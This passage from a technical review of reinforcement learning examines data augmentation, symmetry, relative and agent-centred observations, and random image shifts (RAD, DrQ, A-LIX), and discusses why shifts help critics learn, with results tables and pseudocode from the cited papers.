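Moving the agent and goal together in stored transitions causes a different problem. A real step from 14 to 15, moved by −10, becomes a step from 4 to 5, which the wall blocks. A critic trained on such copies will learn that the agent can pass through the wall. The program could discard these copies, but only if it knows where the walls are. A better solution is to add the walls to the agent's observation and shift them with everything else.

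Chang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Partially Equivariant Reinforcement Learning in Symmetry-Breaking Environments*, tested this kind of failure with rotations instead of shifts. In their grid world, the agent observed only its own coordinates and the goal's, and could not see the fixed obstacles. One DQN agent had a strictly equivariant network, so if the positions of the agent and goal were rotated by 90 degrees around the centre of the grid, its chosen action rotated with them. As the researchers added obstacles, this agent's performance fell much faster than an ordinary DQN agent's.

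The harm can spread far beyond the obstacles, because bootstrapping passes an error next to a wall on to the estimates for the cells before it. Chang and colleagues prove a limit on the result:

largest error in the Q-values ≤ largest error in a single update / (1 − γ)

The single-update error comes from wrongly assuming that rewards and dynamics are symmetrical. With γ = 0.99, errors in the Q-values could be 100 times as large in the worst case, but the actual error may be much smaller.

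Their remedy applies the symmetry only where it holds. The program trains two networks to predict the next state, one constrained by the symmetry and one unconstrained. Where the two predictions differ by an unusually large amount, the agent switches from a symmetrical critic and policy to unrestricted ones. This agent did best in the grid world with obstacles, and without obstacles it behaved like the strictly symmetrical agent. In a simulated swimming task where the symmetry is almost exact, strict symmetry gave slightly better final results. The method needs extra networks and more computation, and offers little benefit when something like gravity breaks the symmetry everywhere.

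### Training on copies that could have happened

*Understanding when Dynamics-Invariant Data Augmentations Benefit Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Updates* (Corrado and Hanna, 2023) gives an exact condition for a safe augmented copy of a transition. A transition is valid if taking its action in its starting state could lead to its next state, and its reward is the one the environment would give. An augmentation is dynamics-invariant if it turns every valid transition into another valid one. A valid transition only has to be possible, so in a stochastic environment the copies could still make a rare outcome look common.

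It is easy to misjudge which augmentations are valid. Corrado and Hanna wanted to swap the left and right legs of Walker2d, a standard simulated robot that looks symmetrical. They found that its left foot had a friction of 1.9 and its right foot 0.9, probably because of a typo, so they had to correct the robot before mirrored copies of its steps were valid.

Their algorithm works with any off-policy method and has two replay buffers:

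```
for every step in the environment:
    store the real transition in the first buffer
    make m augmented copies and store them in the second buffer
    when an update is due:
        draw n transitions from the first buffer
        draw α × n transitions from the second buffer
        update the critic and the policy on both sets together
```

Separate buffers keep the proportion of real and augmented data the same in every update. This matters because an agent can do badly when it learns mostly from data that its own policy did not produce.

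They first tried this in a toy task, Goal2D, where a dot has 100 steps to reach a goal in an empty square. One augmentation moved only the dot to a random position and recomputed the reward. Another rotated the dot, the goal and the dot's action together by 90, 180 or 270 degrees. Each added one copy of every real transition, which doubled the data. For comparison, other agents collected two or eight times as much real data between updates.

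Agents with either augmentation learned faster than agents with twice as much real data. Moving the dot alone was nearly as good as having eight times as much real data. This is plausible because real data come from the routes the current policy takes, so collecting more mostly adds data from similar routes, while the augmented copies are spread over the whole square.

The result is less general than it sounds. In four simulated tasks with a robot arm, Corrado and Hanna moved the goal to a random place and recomputed the reward. This doubled the speed of learning when the arm had to push an object to a target, but the same amount of extra real data was generally as good or better. The eightfold figure comes from moving the agent alone, which creates new distances to the goal. It isn't evidence for a common shift, because that leaves those distances unchanged. Corrado and Hanna did not test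 a common shift, and Derstroff and colleagues applied theirs only after training, so the argument for training with one rests mainly on the algebra.

### What makes the copies useful

An augmentation could speed up learning by showing the agent a wider variety of states and actions, which Corrado and Hanna call coverage. It could also increase the reward density, their term for the share of stored transitions that reach the goal. Copies that place the agent at the goal might be especially valuable because, in their tasks, the agent gets a distinct reward only there.

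To separate the effect of coverage from that of added successes, they made copies that never showed success. In three of the four robot-arm tasks, these copies were as useful as ordinary random ones, so coverage alone explained the benefit. In the pushing task and Goal2D, the copies without successes helped, but less than ordinary ones did.

Corrado and Hanna also varied the share of copies that showed success. In Goal2D, a share of 1% sped up learning considerably, and 10% added little more. The share made almost no difference in two of the arm tasks, and 5% was best in the other two. Large shares slowed learning in Goal2D and in those last two tasks, probably because the agent overestimated how often its actions lead to success. Corrado and Hanna conclude that coverage often matters much more than reward density.

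The third factor is how often the agent reuses its copies. The augmented replay ratio measures this as the number of updates per augmented transition generated, so making more copies lowers it. In the hardest test, where the arm had to pick up an object and put it somewhere else, the agent learned nothing with one update for every two new copies but reached a 100% success rate with one for every 16. Each update used the same amount of augmented data in both cases, but the agent with more copies had a greater variety to draw on. Adding more augmented data to each update was a worse option because it required more computation and sometimes harmed performance.

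They also tested generalisation by training the arm on goals in one quarter of the usual area and testing it on the whole area. Greater coverage and a lower replay ratio helped too. In Goal2D, agents that trained on rotated copies succeeded every time on the full range of goals, whatever the replay ratio. This is expected if their training goals were also in one quarter of the square, since rotations by multiples of 90 degrees move that quarter onto the other three.

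### Choosing where to move the agent

A shifted copy of a recording can be physically valid and still be a bad example to learn from. Suppose a recording shows a four-legged robot walking right in a maze. If a program moves the recording to a corridor where the goal is on the left, every step is still physically correct, but the robot is walking away from the goal.

Corrado, Qu and colleagues (2023), in *Guided Data Augmentation for Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, studied this problem in agents that learn from a fixed dataset and can't try out what they have learned. They generated a million augmented transitions from between one and ten recorded runs of a task. Random copies often helped in simple mazes and simulated soccer. In the smallest maze for the four-legged robot, random copies gave worse results than no augmentation with all three learning algorithms. In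 the medium maze and a car-parking task, they gave worse results with two of the three.

In guided augmentation, a person writes rules for which copies to keep. For the four-legged robot, the researchers divided the maze into cells and marked the direction of the shortest path in each. The program placed a recording in a cell only if the cell was near the route and the robot's movement was within 45 degrees of the marked direction. In the medium maze, the return was three times that of the next best method.

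They also tried it on a real robot that had to dribble a ball into a goal. The dataset was a single recording in which the robot fumbled the ball and took an indirect route.

| Training data | Easy start | Hard start |
|---|---|---|
| The recording alone | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| With random copies | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| With guided copies | 8 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

The policy that produced the recording succeeded in 9 of 10 attempts from the easy start and 2 of 10 from the hard one. With only ten attempts each, the difference between scores of 8 and 4 could be luck, but the difference between 7 and 0 is hard to explain by luck.

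Some of this improvement comes from knowledge that the other methods did not have. Marking the shortest path through a maze, for example, already solves a large part of the problem. Someone also has to write new rules for each task, and Corrado and colleagues note that this would be difficult for a game like chess, where it is hard to tell whether a few moves represent progress.

Guided augmentation also does not prevent agents from memorising positions. The four-legged robot observes its own coordinates but not the walls or the goal, which never move, so it has to learn what to do at each place in this particular maze. The guided copies help it do so. If its observed coordinates were randomly shifted, it could not tell where it was in the maze.

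### Blending neighbouring experiences

A newer method for fixed datasets avoids the need for hand-written rules by staying close to the recorded data. Gao, Zhao and Liu (2026), in *Improving Generalization and Robustness in Offline Reinforcement Learning via Boundary-Aware Data Augmentation*, create each new transition by moving a recorded one part of the way towards a neighbour:

new state = state + α × (neighbour's state − state)

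The program changes the action, the reward and the next state in the same way, using the same α. The neighbour is either an adjacent step or the most similar state in the whole dataset. The "boundary" in the title is a limit on α that depends on the distance to the neighbour, not a wall.

This method assumes that the environment behaves almost linearly over short distances, whereas a coordinate shift relies on a symmetry. Gao and colleagues prove that the possible error grows with the distance between the blended states, and their experimental results are consistent with this. They trained agents on 10% of the usual data for three simulated walking and hopping robots. The table gives total scores over 12 datasets.

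| Augmentation | Total score |
|---|---|
| None | 529.6 |
| Blending random pairs (Mixup) | 383.4 |
| Multiplying the state by a random factor | 502.7 |
| Adding random noise to the state | 525.4 |
| Blending with the step before or after | 619.7 |
| Blending with the most similar state | 620.8 |

Blending with neighbours improved the total by about 17%, while blending random pairs reduced it by 28%. Agents trained on all the data without augmentation scored 849.9, so blending with neighbours recovered less than a third of the score lost by training on less data.

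These scores are for the same robots and tasks that produced the data. The standard observations for these robots also leave out their horizontal position, so the experiment can't show whether blending reduces reliance on that position. In a maze, blending could be risky, because a blend of two nearby points on opposite sides of a thin wall might be inside the wall.

### Leaving the coordinates out

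If an agent doesn't need to know its position, the simplest remedy is to leave its position out of the input. Some designers of robot policies have also tried this. In Gymnasium's *Humanoid*, a standard task, a simulated person has to walk forward as fast as possible without falling. By default, the agent receives 348 numbers, which do not include the torso's x- and y-coordinates. According to the documentation, leaving them out can encourage "position-agnostic behavior". A setting restores them, for a total of 350.

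This works because the floor is the same everywhere and the reward depends on speed, so the best way to move a leg is the same at 3 metres as at 30. The agent still receives the torso's velocity and height. It needs the height because the episode ends if the torso drops below 1 metre. Every episode starts within about a centimetre of the same spot, so the x-coordinate would mostly show how far the agent had got, making it a misleading cue like the timer in *Sonic*.

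Leaving out absolute position is a stronger remedy than randomly shifting it, since the agent can't rely on a number it never receives. It also adds no computation. But it only works if the task doesn't depend on location. If the humanoid had to reach a particular spot, it would need at least the distance and direction to that spot.

### Replacing absolute positions with relative ones

When the agent does have a target, designers can give it the target's relative position. *Understanding reinforcement learned crowds* (2022) compares absolute, relative and egocentric observations for simulated pedestrians. Egocentric observations also rotate the target's relative position to match the direction the agent is facing. Relative and egocentric observations let an agent reuse in one place what it learned in another, while absolute ones may help pedestrians coordinate.

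In that paper's definition, a relative observation still includes the agent's own absolute position. This has to be removed, because a controller can use it to memorise the goal. With inputs *x* and g − x and the goal always at 7, the simple controller described earlier can put a weight of −k on *x* and 0 on g − x, and set the constant to 7k. Its output is then k(7 − x), so it has memorised the goal without using the relative position.

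Derstroff and colleagues removed absolute position from their Atari agents' input by giving them only positions relative to the player. This made the agents immune to shifts and also improved their scores in the original games. On a scale where a human scores 1, the transformer's average rose from 0.54 to 1.10 and the plain network's from 0.62 to 0.77. The transformer's gain was especially large because of a few games, such as Asterix. With absolute positions, both agents scored below one that learned from the screen image, which got 0.69.

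In simulated table football, a transformer given all positions relative to the ball beat one given absolute positions by almost 50,000 goals to 73. That margin exaggerates the benefit of relative positions, because the absolute transformer was a weak opponent that did much worse than a plain network with absolute positions. The plain network scored 330 of 50,000 goals against the relative transformer.

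The main drawback is that someone has to choose the anchor for each task, and in Tag a bad choice removed almost all of the benefit. The experiments also assumed perfect knowledge of every object's position. Derstroff and colleagues expect relative positions to help less in tasks where the fixed frame matters.

### Putting the agent at the centre of its view

The same remedy can also work for agents that see a map, if the view moves with them. *Extrapolation in Gridworld Markov-Decision Processes* (2020) illustrates the benefit with a small grid, which the agent receives as a list of cells, each with its own weights. An agent at (2, 1) is number 15 in the list and an agent at (4, 1) is number 29, so learning not to walk into the wall at (2, 1) hardly helps at (4, 1). If the grid is always centred on the agent, a wall on a given side of it always appears in the same place.

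An agent-centred view can make training harder, because distant objects may be out of sight. In *Environmental drivers of systematicity and generalization in a situated agent* (2019), agents in a grid world had to put objects in particular places, such as on a bed. They took longer to learn when the view scrolled with them, but they generalised better. A control experiment suggested that this was because of the stable frame of reference, rather than the need to remember things they could no longer see.

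Ye, Khalifa and colleagues (2020), in *Rotation, Translation, and Cropping for Zero-Shot Generalization*, compared combinations of three changes to the view: centring the picture on the player, rotating it so that the player always faced up, and cropping it to the player's immediate surroundings. They trained three agents for each combination and tested them on new levels. In Simple Zelda, the key and door were always to the left of the start in training and always to the right in testing. In Zelda and Solarfox, the agents trained on only five levels. The table shows the percentage of new levels won.

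| View | Simple Zelda | Zelda | Solarfox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed view of the whole level | 0.0 | 0.4 | 49.0 |
| Rotated | 70.5 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| Centred | 3.8 | 1.0 | 86.1 |
| Centred and rotated | 49.0 | 0.9 | 55.1 |
| Centred and cropped | 14.9 | 5.2 | 90.7 |
| Centred, cropped and rotated | 62.9 | 22.0 | 86.4 |

With the fixed view, agents won every training level of Simple Zelda but no test levels, because they had memorised "go left". Centring barely helped, because it doesn't change which direction is left. CoinRun agents had the same problem when they learned to run right. Rotation did help, because each episode started with the player facing a random direction, so the key could appear on any side of the rotated picture. In Solarfox, where the player has to keep away from bullets and the edges of the screen, centring alone raised the win rate from 49% to 86%.

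Zelda also has walls and moving enemies, and only the combination of all three changes made much difference. Ye and colleagues suggest that a small patch around the player is more likely than a picture of a whole level to resemble something from another level. Even so, the agents won only 22% of new levels. They won 66% of the training levels, compared with 77% for the fixed view, although both figures varied a lot between levels and agents.

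The player's figure also looked slightly different depending on how far the view was rotated, and the agents used those few pixels to work out which way was left on the original map. Ye and colleagues had not expected this and had to replace the figure with a plain square, which improved the test results in every experiment.

Cropping can also hide things the agent needs. In a fourth game, Boulderdash, the player has to collect ten diamonds before leaving. Agents with a cropped view won about 10% of their training levels, against 19% with the fixed view. No version won more than 1% of new levels. The screen doesn't show how many diamonds the player has collected, and the agents had no long-term memory to keep count, so a better view of the surroundings could not solve that problem.

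## Randomly shifting images: the method and why it speeds learning

An agent that learns from images has no list of coordinates to shift, so random image shift moves the whole picture by a few pixels each time the agent trains on it. On a standard set of simulated control tasks, this raised one algorithm's scores about fourfold. Much of the benefit seems to come from preventing the critic from memorising its own early mistakes. Experiments since 2022 count against the more obvious explanation that the agent learns to ignore absolute position.

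### Padding and cropping

Kostrikov, Yarats and Fergus (2020), in *Image Augmentation Is All You Need*, randomly shift images of 84 by 84 pixels. They repeat the edge pixels to add a border 4 pixels wide, which makes the image 92 by 92, and then cut out an 84-by-84 window at a random position. This moves the contents by up to 4 pixels left or right and up to 4 pixels up or down, so there are 9 × 9 = 81 possible positions.

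A row of five pixels with the values [1, 2, 3, 4, 5] shows what happens at the edges. With a border of one pixel, the row becomes [1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 5]. The three possible crops are [1, 1, 2, 3, 4], [1, 2, 3, 4, 5] and [2, 3, 4, 5, 5]. The first moves everything to the right and loses the 5. In most simulated control tasks, the edges of the image show only background, so the agent loses little that it needs.

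Agents usually receive several consecutive frames at once, because a single image doesn't show how fast things are moving. All the frames in a stack need the same offset. Suppose a ball moves 2 pixels to the right between two frames. If each frame had its own offset, the ball could seem to move anywhere from 6 pixels left to 10 pixels right.

```
RANDOM IMAGE SHIFT
for each stack of frames in a training batch:
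    repeat the edge pixels to add 4 pixels on every side
    draw one horizontal and one vertical offset, from 0 to 8
    cut the same 84 × 84 window out of every frame in the stack
```

The shift applies only to training batches, and the agent acts on unshifted images. The program draws new offsets whenever it takes a stack from the replay buffer, so the network rarely trains on exactly the same pixels twice.

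A four-pixel shift is less than 5% of the image's width, so it disturbs the input much less than a large random coordinate shift does. A mouse that always runs to the top right corner of a maze could keep doing so, because the corner would still be in the top right of every shifted image.

### RAD and DrQ

Two groups published methods based on this idea within days of each other in 2020. The simpler one is RAD, from *Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Data*, which transforms the images in each batch without changing the learning algorithm, so it works with both PPO and SAC. On control tasks, RAD usually shifted images by rendering them at 100 by 100 pixels and cropping them to 84 by 84 at a random position, which needs no artificial border. A variant called random translate places the whole image at a random position in a larger empty frame, so nothing is cut off.

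Kostrikov and colleagues' method, DrQ (data-regularized Q), also changes how the critic learns. It assumes that shifting an image does not change its Q-values, in which case any differences between the critic's estimates for shifted copies of a state are errors. Averaging over several copies cancels out some of these errors. DrQ averages over *K* copies of the next state to compute the target and *M* copies of the current state to compute the estimates.

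```
DrQ, CRITIC UPDATE
for each transition (state, action, reward, next state) in the batch:
    make K shifted copies of the next state
    for each copy:
        let the policy choose an action
        rate that action with the slow-moving copy of the critic
    target = reward + γ × (average of the K ratings)

    make M shifted copies of the state
    for each copy:
        error = (critic's rating of the recorded action − target)²
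    adjust the critic to reduce the average of the M errors
```

Suppose *K* and *M* are both 2, the reward is 1 and γ is 0.99. The two copies of the next state get ratings of 10.4 and 9.6, which average 10, so the target is 1 + 0.99 × 10 = 10.9. With only one copy, the target would be either 11.3 or 10.5. If the critic rates the recorded action at 10.1 in one copy of the current state and 11.3 in the other, training pulls both ratings towards 10.9 and therefore towards each other.

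DrQ draws separate offsets for the current state and the next one. The critic can still learn from these images because it never compares them, and the next state only contributes a number to the target. The separate offsets would be a problem for a network that had to predict one image from the other. DrQ also trains the actor on shifted images.

With *K* = 1 and *M* = 1, DrQ does no averaging and is the same method as RAD apart from details such as the type of augmentation. In Kostrikov and colleagues' ablation, shifts without averaging clearly improved on plain SAC. Larger values of *K* and *M* generally helped further, especially on harder tasks such as Cheetah Run, where a two-legged robot has to run as fast as it can. The researchers set both to 2 as a compromise between performance and computation.

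### Results on the training task

Both groups tested their methods on the DeepMind Control suite, a collection of simulated tasks such as walking, balancing a pole or catching a ball in a cup. The table gives average returns, out of a maximum of 1,000, after 500,000 environment steps. The DrQ scores come from Kostrikov and colleagues, and the others come from the RAD paper.

| Task | SAC from images | RAD | DrQ | SAC from joint positions and velocities |
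|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finger Spin | 192 | 947 | 938 | 923 |
| Cartpole Swingup | 419 | 863 | 868 | 848 |
| Reacher Easy | 145 | 955 | 942 | 923 |
| Cheetah Run | 197 | 728 | 660 | 795 |
| Walker Walk | 42 | 918 | 921 | 948 |
| Ball in Cup Catch | 312 | 974 | 963 | 974 |

SAC without shifts learned slowly, and its score on Walker Walk fell from 127 after 100,000 steps as training continued. With shifts, an agent learning from images did about as well as one that received the exact positions and velocities of its joints. The table is weak evidence on whether DrQ's averaging is worthwhile, because the two methods were run with different code and settings. Kostrikov and colleagues' ablation is better evidence because it changed only *K* and *M*.

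These scores measure sample efficiency, not generalisation, because each agent was tested in the same environment it trained in. The RAD paper points this out and uses unseen Procgen levels to study generalisation. The table also doesn't show whether an agent relies on absolute position.

Kostrikov and colleagues nevertheless describe the problem that shifts solve as overfitting. They trained SAC on three tasks with five encoders, the convolutional layers that turn an image into features. The encoders came from earlier work and had 220,000 to 2.4 million parameters. Without shifts, the larger encoders did worse, but with shifts all five did about equally well. They also tried replacing the one large update per step with four updates, each on a quarter as much data. This hurt performance on some tasks without shifts, but sped up learning with DrQ.

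Both results look like overfitting, since large networks and repeated training on the same data are its usual causes. The agents have no held-out levels here, so there is no generalisation gap to measure, and any overfitting must be to the limited experience in the replay buffer.

Shifts did better than the alternatives the two groups tried. Kostrikov and colleagues compared them with rotating the image slightly, changing its brightness, mirroring it and blanking out part of it. In the RAD paper's comparison on Walker Walk, cropping and translating had the largest effects of any single augmentation.

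### Mixed results in Atari games

Kostrikov and colleagues also added DrQ to a version of DQN and trained it on 26 Atari games for 100,000 steps each, about two hours of play. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a human scores 1, the median score rose from 0.058 to 0.268. The average score improved in 24 games and fell in two, Assault and Private Eye. The program also varied the brightness of the images in these tests, so the shifts may not account for all of the improvement.

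Stooke, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Decoupling Representation Learning from Reinforcement Learning*, got more mixed results when they used shifts to pretrain an encoder. They trained the encoder, without rewards, to match each image with one from a few steps later in the same episode, then froze it and trained an agent on top of it. Shifting the images during pretraining helped in some Atari games and hurt in others, including Gravitar. Shifting each image with a probability of only 0.1 removed most of the harm in Gravitar and kept some of the benefit in other games.

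A plausible reason is that Atari games have a fixed frame and important objects near the edges of the screen, though Stooke and colleagues did not test this. The result concerns how an encoder learns to match images, so it doesn't show that applying shifts during reinforcement learning would hurt performance on the same games.

### Evidence against the invariance explanation

In *Stabilizing Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning from Pixels*, Cetin, Ball and colleagues (2022) doubted the assumption in most early papers that shifts work by teaching the agent translation invariance. Their reason was that the camera in the DeepMind Control suite is fixed relative to the agent. The runner in Cheetah Run, for example, stays near the middle of the picture however far it goes, so the agent never has to cope with a shifted view.

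Cetin and colleagues tested the idea with DrQ-v2, the successor to DrQ. It replaces SAC with a simpler actor-critic method and adds up the real rewards of three steps before it bootstraps. *V-Simba* (2026) still describes DrQ-v2 as the de facto architecture for many recent methods that learn from images. They trained DrQ-v2 on Cheetah Run with shifts and turned the shifts off after 500,000 steps. The agent's performance then rose slightly, though it should have dropped if the agent needed constant practice at ignoring position. Agents trained without shifts from the start made no consistent progress. When the researchers turned the shifts off after only 200,000 steps, the agents still nearly caught up with ordinary DrQ-v2.

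This result alone doesn't rule out the invariance explanation, because an agent might learn the invariance early and keep it. A second experiment makes that less likely. Cetin and colleagues recorded 500,000 steps of an expert agent on Cheetah Run and trained a network to copy the expert's actions from the unshifted images. It performed as well as the expert. The same kind of network can learn good behaviour without shifts when trained on the right answers, so the difficulty must lie in how reinforcement learning produces the answers the network learns from.

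### A critic that memorises its own noise

To find out when shifts help, Cetin and colleagues split learning into three stages. First they collected 15,000 transitions by taking random actions in Cheetah Run. Then they trained a critic and its encoder on this fixed dataset until the loss stopped falling. Finally they trained an actor to choose the actions that the trained critic rated highest. Shifting the images during the second stage accounted for nearly all of the difference between success and failure, while shifting them during the first or last stage had no apparent effect.

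| How the critic learned | Critic's final loss | Actor's return |
|---|---|---|
| Shifted images | 0.021 | 86.5 |
| Unshifted images | 0.0021 | 9.2 |
| Joint positions and velocities | 0.012 | 79.1 |
| Unshifted images, encoder frozen at its random initial weights | 0.023 | 43.6 |
| Unshifted images, encoder frozen after earlier training with shifts | 0.012 | 77.6 |
| Unshifted images, real rewards added up over 10 steps | 0.003 | 36.5 |

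The best episode in the dataset had a return of 10.8, so a return of 86.5 is a large improvement. Without shifts, the critic's loss was ten times lower, but the actor learned nothing useful from the critic.

Because of bootstrapping, a critic can have a low loss and still be useless. Suppose a transition has a reward of 0, γ is 0.99, and the untrained network happens to output a value of 0.3 for the next state. The target is then 0.99 × 0.3 = 0.297. For another transition, the random value might be −0.2 and the target −0.198. These targets have nothing to do with the task, but a network flexible enough to recognise each image can memorise both and bring its loss close to zero. Random actions in Cheetah Run earn very little reward, so early in training most of the targets consist almost entirely of this noise.

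Cetin and colleagues call this catastrophic self-overfitting. Without shifts, the critic's estimates matched its own targets almost perfectly from the start, but they matched the actual returns much less closely than the estimates of the critic trained with shifts did. They also depended less on the action. When the researchers varied the action and kept the image the same, the estimates varied only about a third as much as those of the critic trained with shifts. The actor learns from differences in the critic's estimates between actions, so it can learn little from a critic that responds mainly to the image.

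They attribute the failure to three conditions combined: a critic that learns only from bootstrapped targets, a convolutional encoder that trains freely alongside it, and rewards that are small and rare at first. Easing any one of these should help. In the table, freezing the encoder helped even when its weights were random, and so did adding up more real rewards before bootstrapping. Scaling up the rewards raised the return to 38.6.

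The critic's memorisation differs from the mouse's habit of going to one corner. The critic memorises arbitrary numbers attached to particular images, and this harms performance on the training task itself.

### How a shift could smooth the learning signal

Cetin and colleagues also propose a mechanism based on the encoder's output, a set of feature maps. These are grids of numbers that correspond to places in the image. During training, each number gets a gradient, a signal for how it should change. In agents trained without shifts, neighbouring numbers received very different gradients, and this pattern persisted from batch to batch. The feature maps developed sudden jumps between neighbouring numbers. On average, small changes in the input image altered these features 2.85 times as much as in agents trained with shifts.

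Suppose the gradients along one row are 6, −2, 6, −2, 6, −2. They consist of a constant part, the average of 2, and a jagged part that alternates between +4 and −4. If the image never moves, each patch of it always gets the same value, and the encoder learns to reproduce the jagged pattern. In DrQ-v2's encoder, shifting the image by two pixels moves its contents one place along the feature map, so a patch that got 6 last time may now get −2.

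Over many random shifts, each patch gets roughly the average for its neighbourhood. Averaging each place with its two neighbours turns a 6 into (−2 + 6 − 2) / 3 ≈ 0.7 and a −2 into (6 − 2 + 6) / 3 ≈ 3.3. The difference between neighbours shrinks from 8 to 2.7, but the consistent part remains. The encoder can no longer easily learn the fine detail that the critic would use to memorise its targets.

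Cetin and colleagues measured this unevenness with a score, the squared difference between neighbouring gradients divided by the squared size of the gradient. Agents trained with shifts had lower scores, and performance tended to improve as the score fell. Good performance could itself have made the gradients smoother, so they also tried smoothing the gradients directly, without shifting any images. They tested blurring the gradients with a filter whose width adapted during training, and a general limit on how sharply the last layer of the encoder can respond to its input. Both helped, but less than ordinary shifts did.

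### A-LIX, which leaves the images alone

A third way of smoothing worked better than shifts. It adds a layer called LIX (local signal mixing), which replaces each number in a feature map with a blend of the numbers around a random nearby point. If two neighbouring values are 10 and 20 and the random point is 0.3 of the way from the first to the second, the new value is 13. When the gradient passes back through this layer, it spreads over the same neighbours. The adaptive version, A-LIX, starts with large random offsets, when the critic's targets are mostly noise, and shrinks them as the gradients become smoother.

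On 12 tasks of medium difficulty from the DeepMind Control suite, A-LIX averaged 720 after 3 million frames, against 671 for DrQ-v2. The advantage was larger on three tasks with a simulated human body, where rewards are rare at first. A-LIX averaged 373 against DrQ-v2's 144 halfway through training, and 592 against 478 at the end. In the 26 Atari games, A-LIX had an average human-normalised score of 0.753, compared with 0.357 for DrQ. A-LIX was built on a different version of DQN from the one DrQ used, so not all of that difference comes from the new layer.

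A-LIX shows that an agent can learn quickly from images without augmentation. It is weaker evidence that random movement doesn't matter, because A-LIX blends features around a random nearby point, which is much like shifting the feature map by a fraction of a cell. The encoder could in principle learn to undo this, so Cetin and colleagues argue that the layer doesn't force the agent to become invariant.

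In a small comparison on four Atari games, LIX generally beat random image shifts, but the shifts did better in Crazy Climber. Cetin and colleagues suggest that invariance to shifts may be useful in that game. So the evidence against the invariance explanation applies mainly to tasks where the view follows the agent, which made up most of their tests.

### Critics that lose the ability to learn

Ma, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Plasticity in Visual Reinforcement Learning*, instead explain the same benefit in terms of plasticity, a network's ability to keep learning from new data. Networks tend to lose plasticity when their targets keep changing, as they do in reinforcement learning. One known remedy is a reset, which periodically gives the last few layers new random weights but keeps the replay buffer, so that the agent can relearn from its stored experience.

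Ma and colleagues trained DrQ-v2 with and without shifts, and with and without resets. If shifts work by preserving plasticity, resets should help only agents trained without shifts. Resets consistently and markedly improved the performance of those agents, but with shifts they improved it slightly at best and sometimes made it worse. Shifts alone also worked better than resets alone. On Cheetah Run, shifts did better than six other remedies for lost plasticity, including penalising large weights and normalising the output of each layer.

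This experiment fits both the plasticity account and self-overfitting. A reset erases whatever noise the last layers have memorised, and by that time the buffer holds more rewarding experience to relearn from. Under either account, an agent whose critic had never memorised noise would gain little from resets.

To find out which part of the agent loses plasticity, Ma and colleagues counted active units, the share of neurons with an output above zero:

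fraction of active units = (number of neurons with output > 0) / (number of neurons)

They counted separately in the encoder, the actor and the critic, where "critic" means only the dense layers after the encoder. Shifts raised the critic's fraction almost to that of a new network. The fractions in the encoder and the actor changed similarly with and without shifts.

They then tested the critic more directly with a technique called plasticity injection. It freezes the old layers, adds the output of a new trainable set, and subtracts the output of an identical frozen set. The two new sets cancel out at first, so the network gets fresh weights to learn with while its predictions stay the same. The researchers trained agents on Walker Run without shifts for a million steps, then turned the shifts on. Giving the critic fresh weights at that point significantly improved performance. In agents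 that had used shifts all along, fresh weights made no difference to either the critic or the actor.

The timing matched what Cetin and colleagues had found. Ma and colleagues could turn shifts off without harm once the critic had recovered from the first phase of training, but performance did not recover if they turned shifts on too late. Shifts also protected agents from extreme early overtraining, in which the agent makes 100,000 updates on its first 2,000 transitions.

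They used this to decide how often an agent should reuse its data. More updates per step should speed up learning, but too many early in training do lasting damage to the critic. On Quadruped Run, a task with a four-legged robot, DrQ-v2 scored 579 with one update for every two steps and 417 with two updates for every step. An agent that started at the lower rate and switched to the higher one when the critic's fraction of active units stopped rising scored 784. All of these agents used shifts, so shifts do not protect the critic completely.

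### The dispute over the encoder

The two accounts agree on most points. Both place the failure in the critic's learning and attribute it to noisy targets early in training. Ma and colleagues cite Cetin and colleagues on how far those targets are from the true values. The two accounts may describe successive stages, in which a critic first fits its own noise and then can't learn anything else. Both also report that shifts provide most of their benefit early in training.

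They disagree about the encoder. Cetin and colleagues attribute the problem mainly to it. They plotted how the critic's loss changes with small changes to the weights. The loss had extreme peaks for the encoder's weights, a common sign of overfitting, but was much smoother for the dense layers' weights. A critic with a frozen encoder also did far better in their experiment, even without shifts.

Ma and colleagues gave DrQ-v2 an encoder already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and froze it. Shifts can't smooth the learning of a frozen encoder, but agents trained with them still did notably better, so smoothing that learning can't be their only benefit. Ma and colleagues conclude that shifts do not work mainly by improving the agent's features.

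Stooke and colleagues had seen something similar two years earlier. Even when their encoder had been trained on shifted images of the same tasks and then frozen, agents in the DeepMind Control suite did best with shifts during reinforcement learning. Shifting the encoder's output instead of the images, by up to half a cell and blending neighbouring values, worked just as well. This is almost the same operation as LIX, but because the encoder was frozen, it must have helped the later layers.

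These results conflict less than they seem to. Cetin and colleagues tested frozen encoders only without shifts, so their experiment doesn't show whether shifts would have helped further. With random frozen weights, the return was 43.6, which left a lot of room for improvement. They also used a small fixed dataset, while the agents in the other two studies collected new data as they learned.

Ma and colleagues' count of active units is weak evidence that the encoder is healthy because, as they acknowledge, the measure has limitations in convolutional networks. An encoder could have plenty of active units and still produce jagged features. The frozen encoders are stronger evidence. They show that shifts help the dense layers, but they don't rule out that shifts also help an encoder that is still learning.

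Another test by Cetin and colleagues suggests how the two parts might combine. They added a faint checkerboard pattern to the feature maps and found that it changed the critic's loss much more in the agent trained without shifts. That agent's dense layers had come to depend on fine detail in the feature maps, so memorising the noise required both an encoder that supplied the detail and dense layers that used it. Shifts would interfere with both, because they smooth the encoder's gradients and move the features so that the dense layers can't rely on the exact value in one cell.

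### Newer evidence from 2025 and 2026

*Mind the GAP! The Challenges of Scale in Pixel-based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sokar and Castro, 2025) points to the connection between the encoder and the first dense layer. Sokar and Castro studied Rainbow on Atari games, with networks four times as wide as usual. Inactive neurons were common in the dense layers and rare in the encoder, as Ma and colleagues' account predicts. Widening only the first dense layer hurt performance about as much as widening the whole network by the same number of parameters.

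Performance also rose sharply when Sokar and Castro gave the dense layers better features, either by making the encoder deeper while keeping the oversized dense layer, or by reducing each feature map to its average before the dense layers, as Trumpp and colleagues did in Impoola. The averaging also left fewer neurons inactive. These results suggest that the problem may lie in how the encoder feeds into the critic, rather than in either one alone. But Sokar and Castro did not test shifts, and Trumpp and colleagues found growing inactivity in an early convolutional layer, so the location of the problem may depend on the algorithm and the task.

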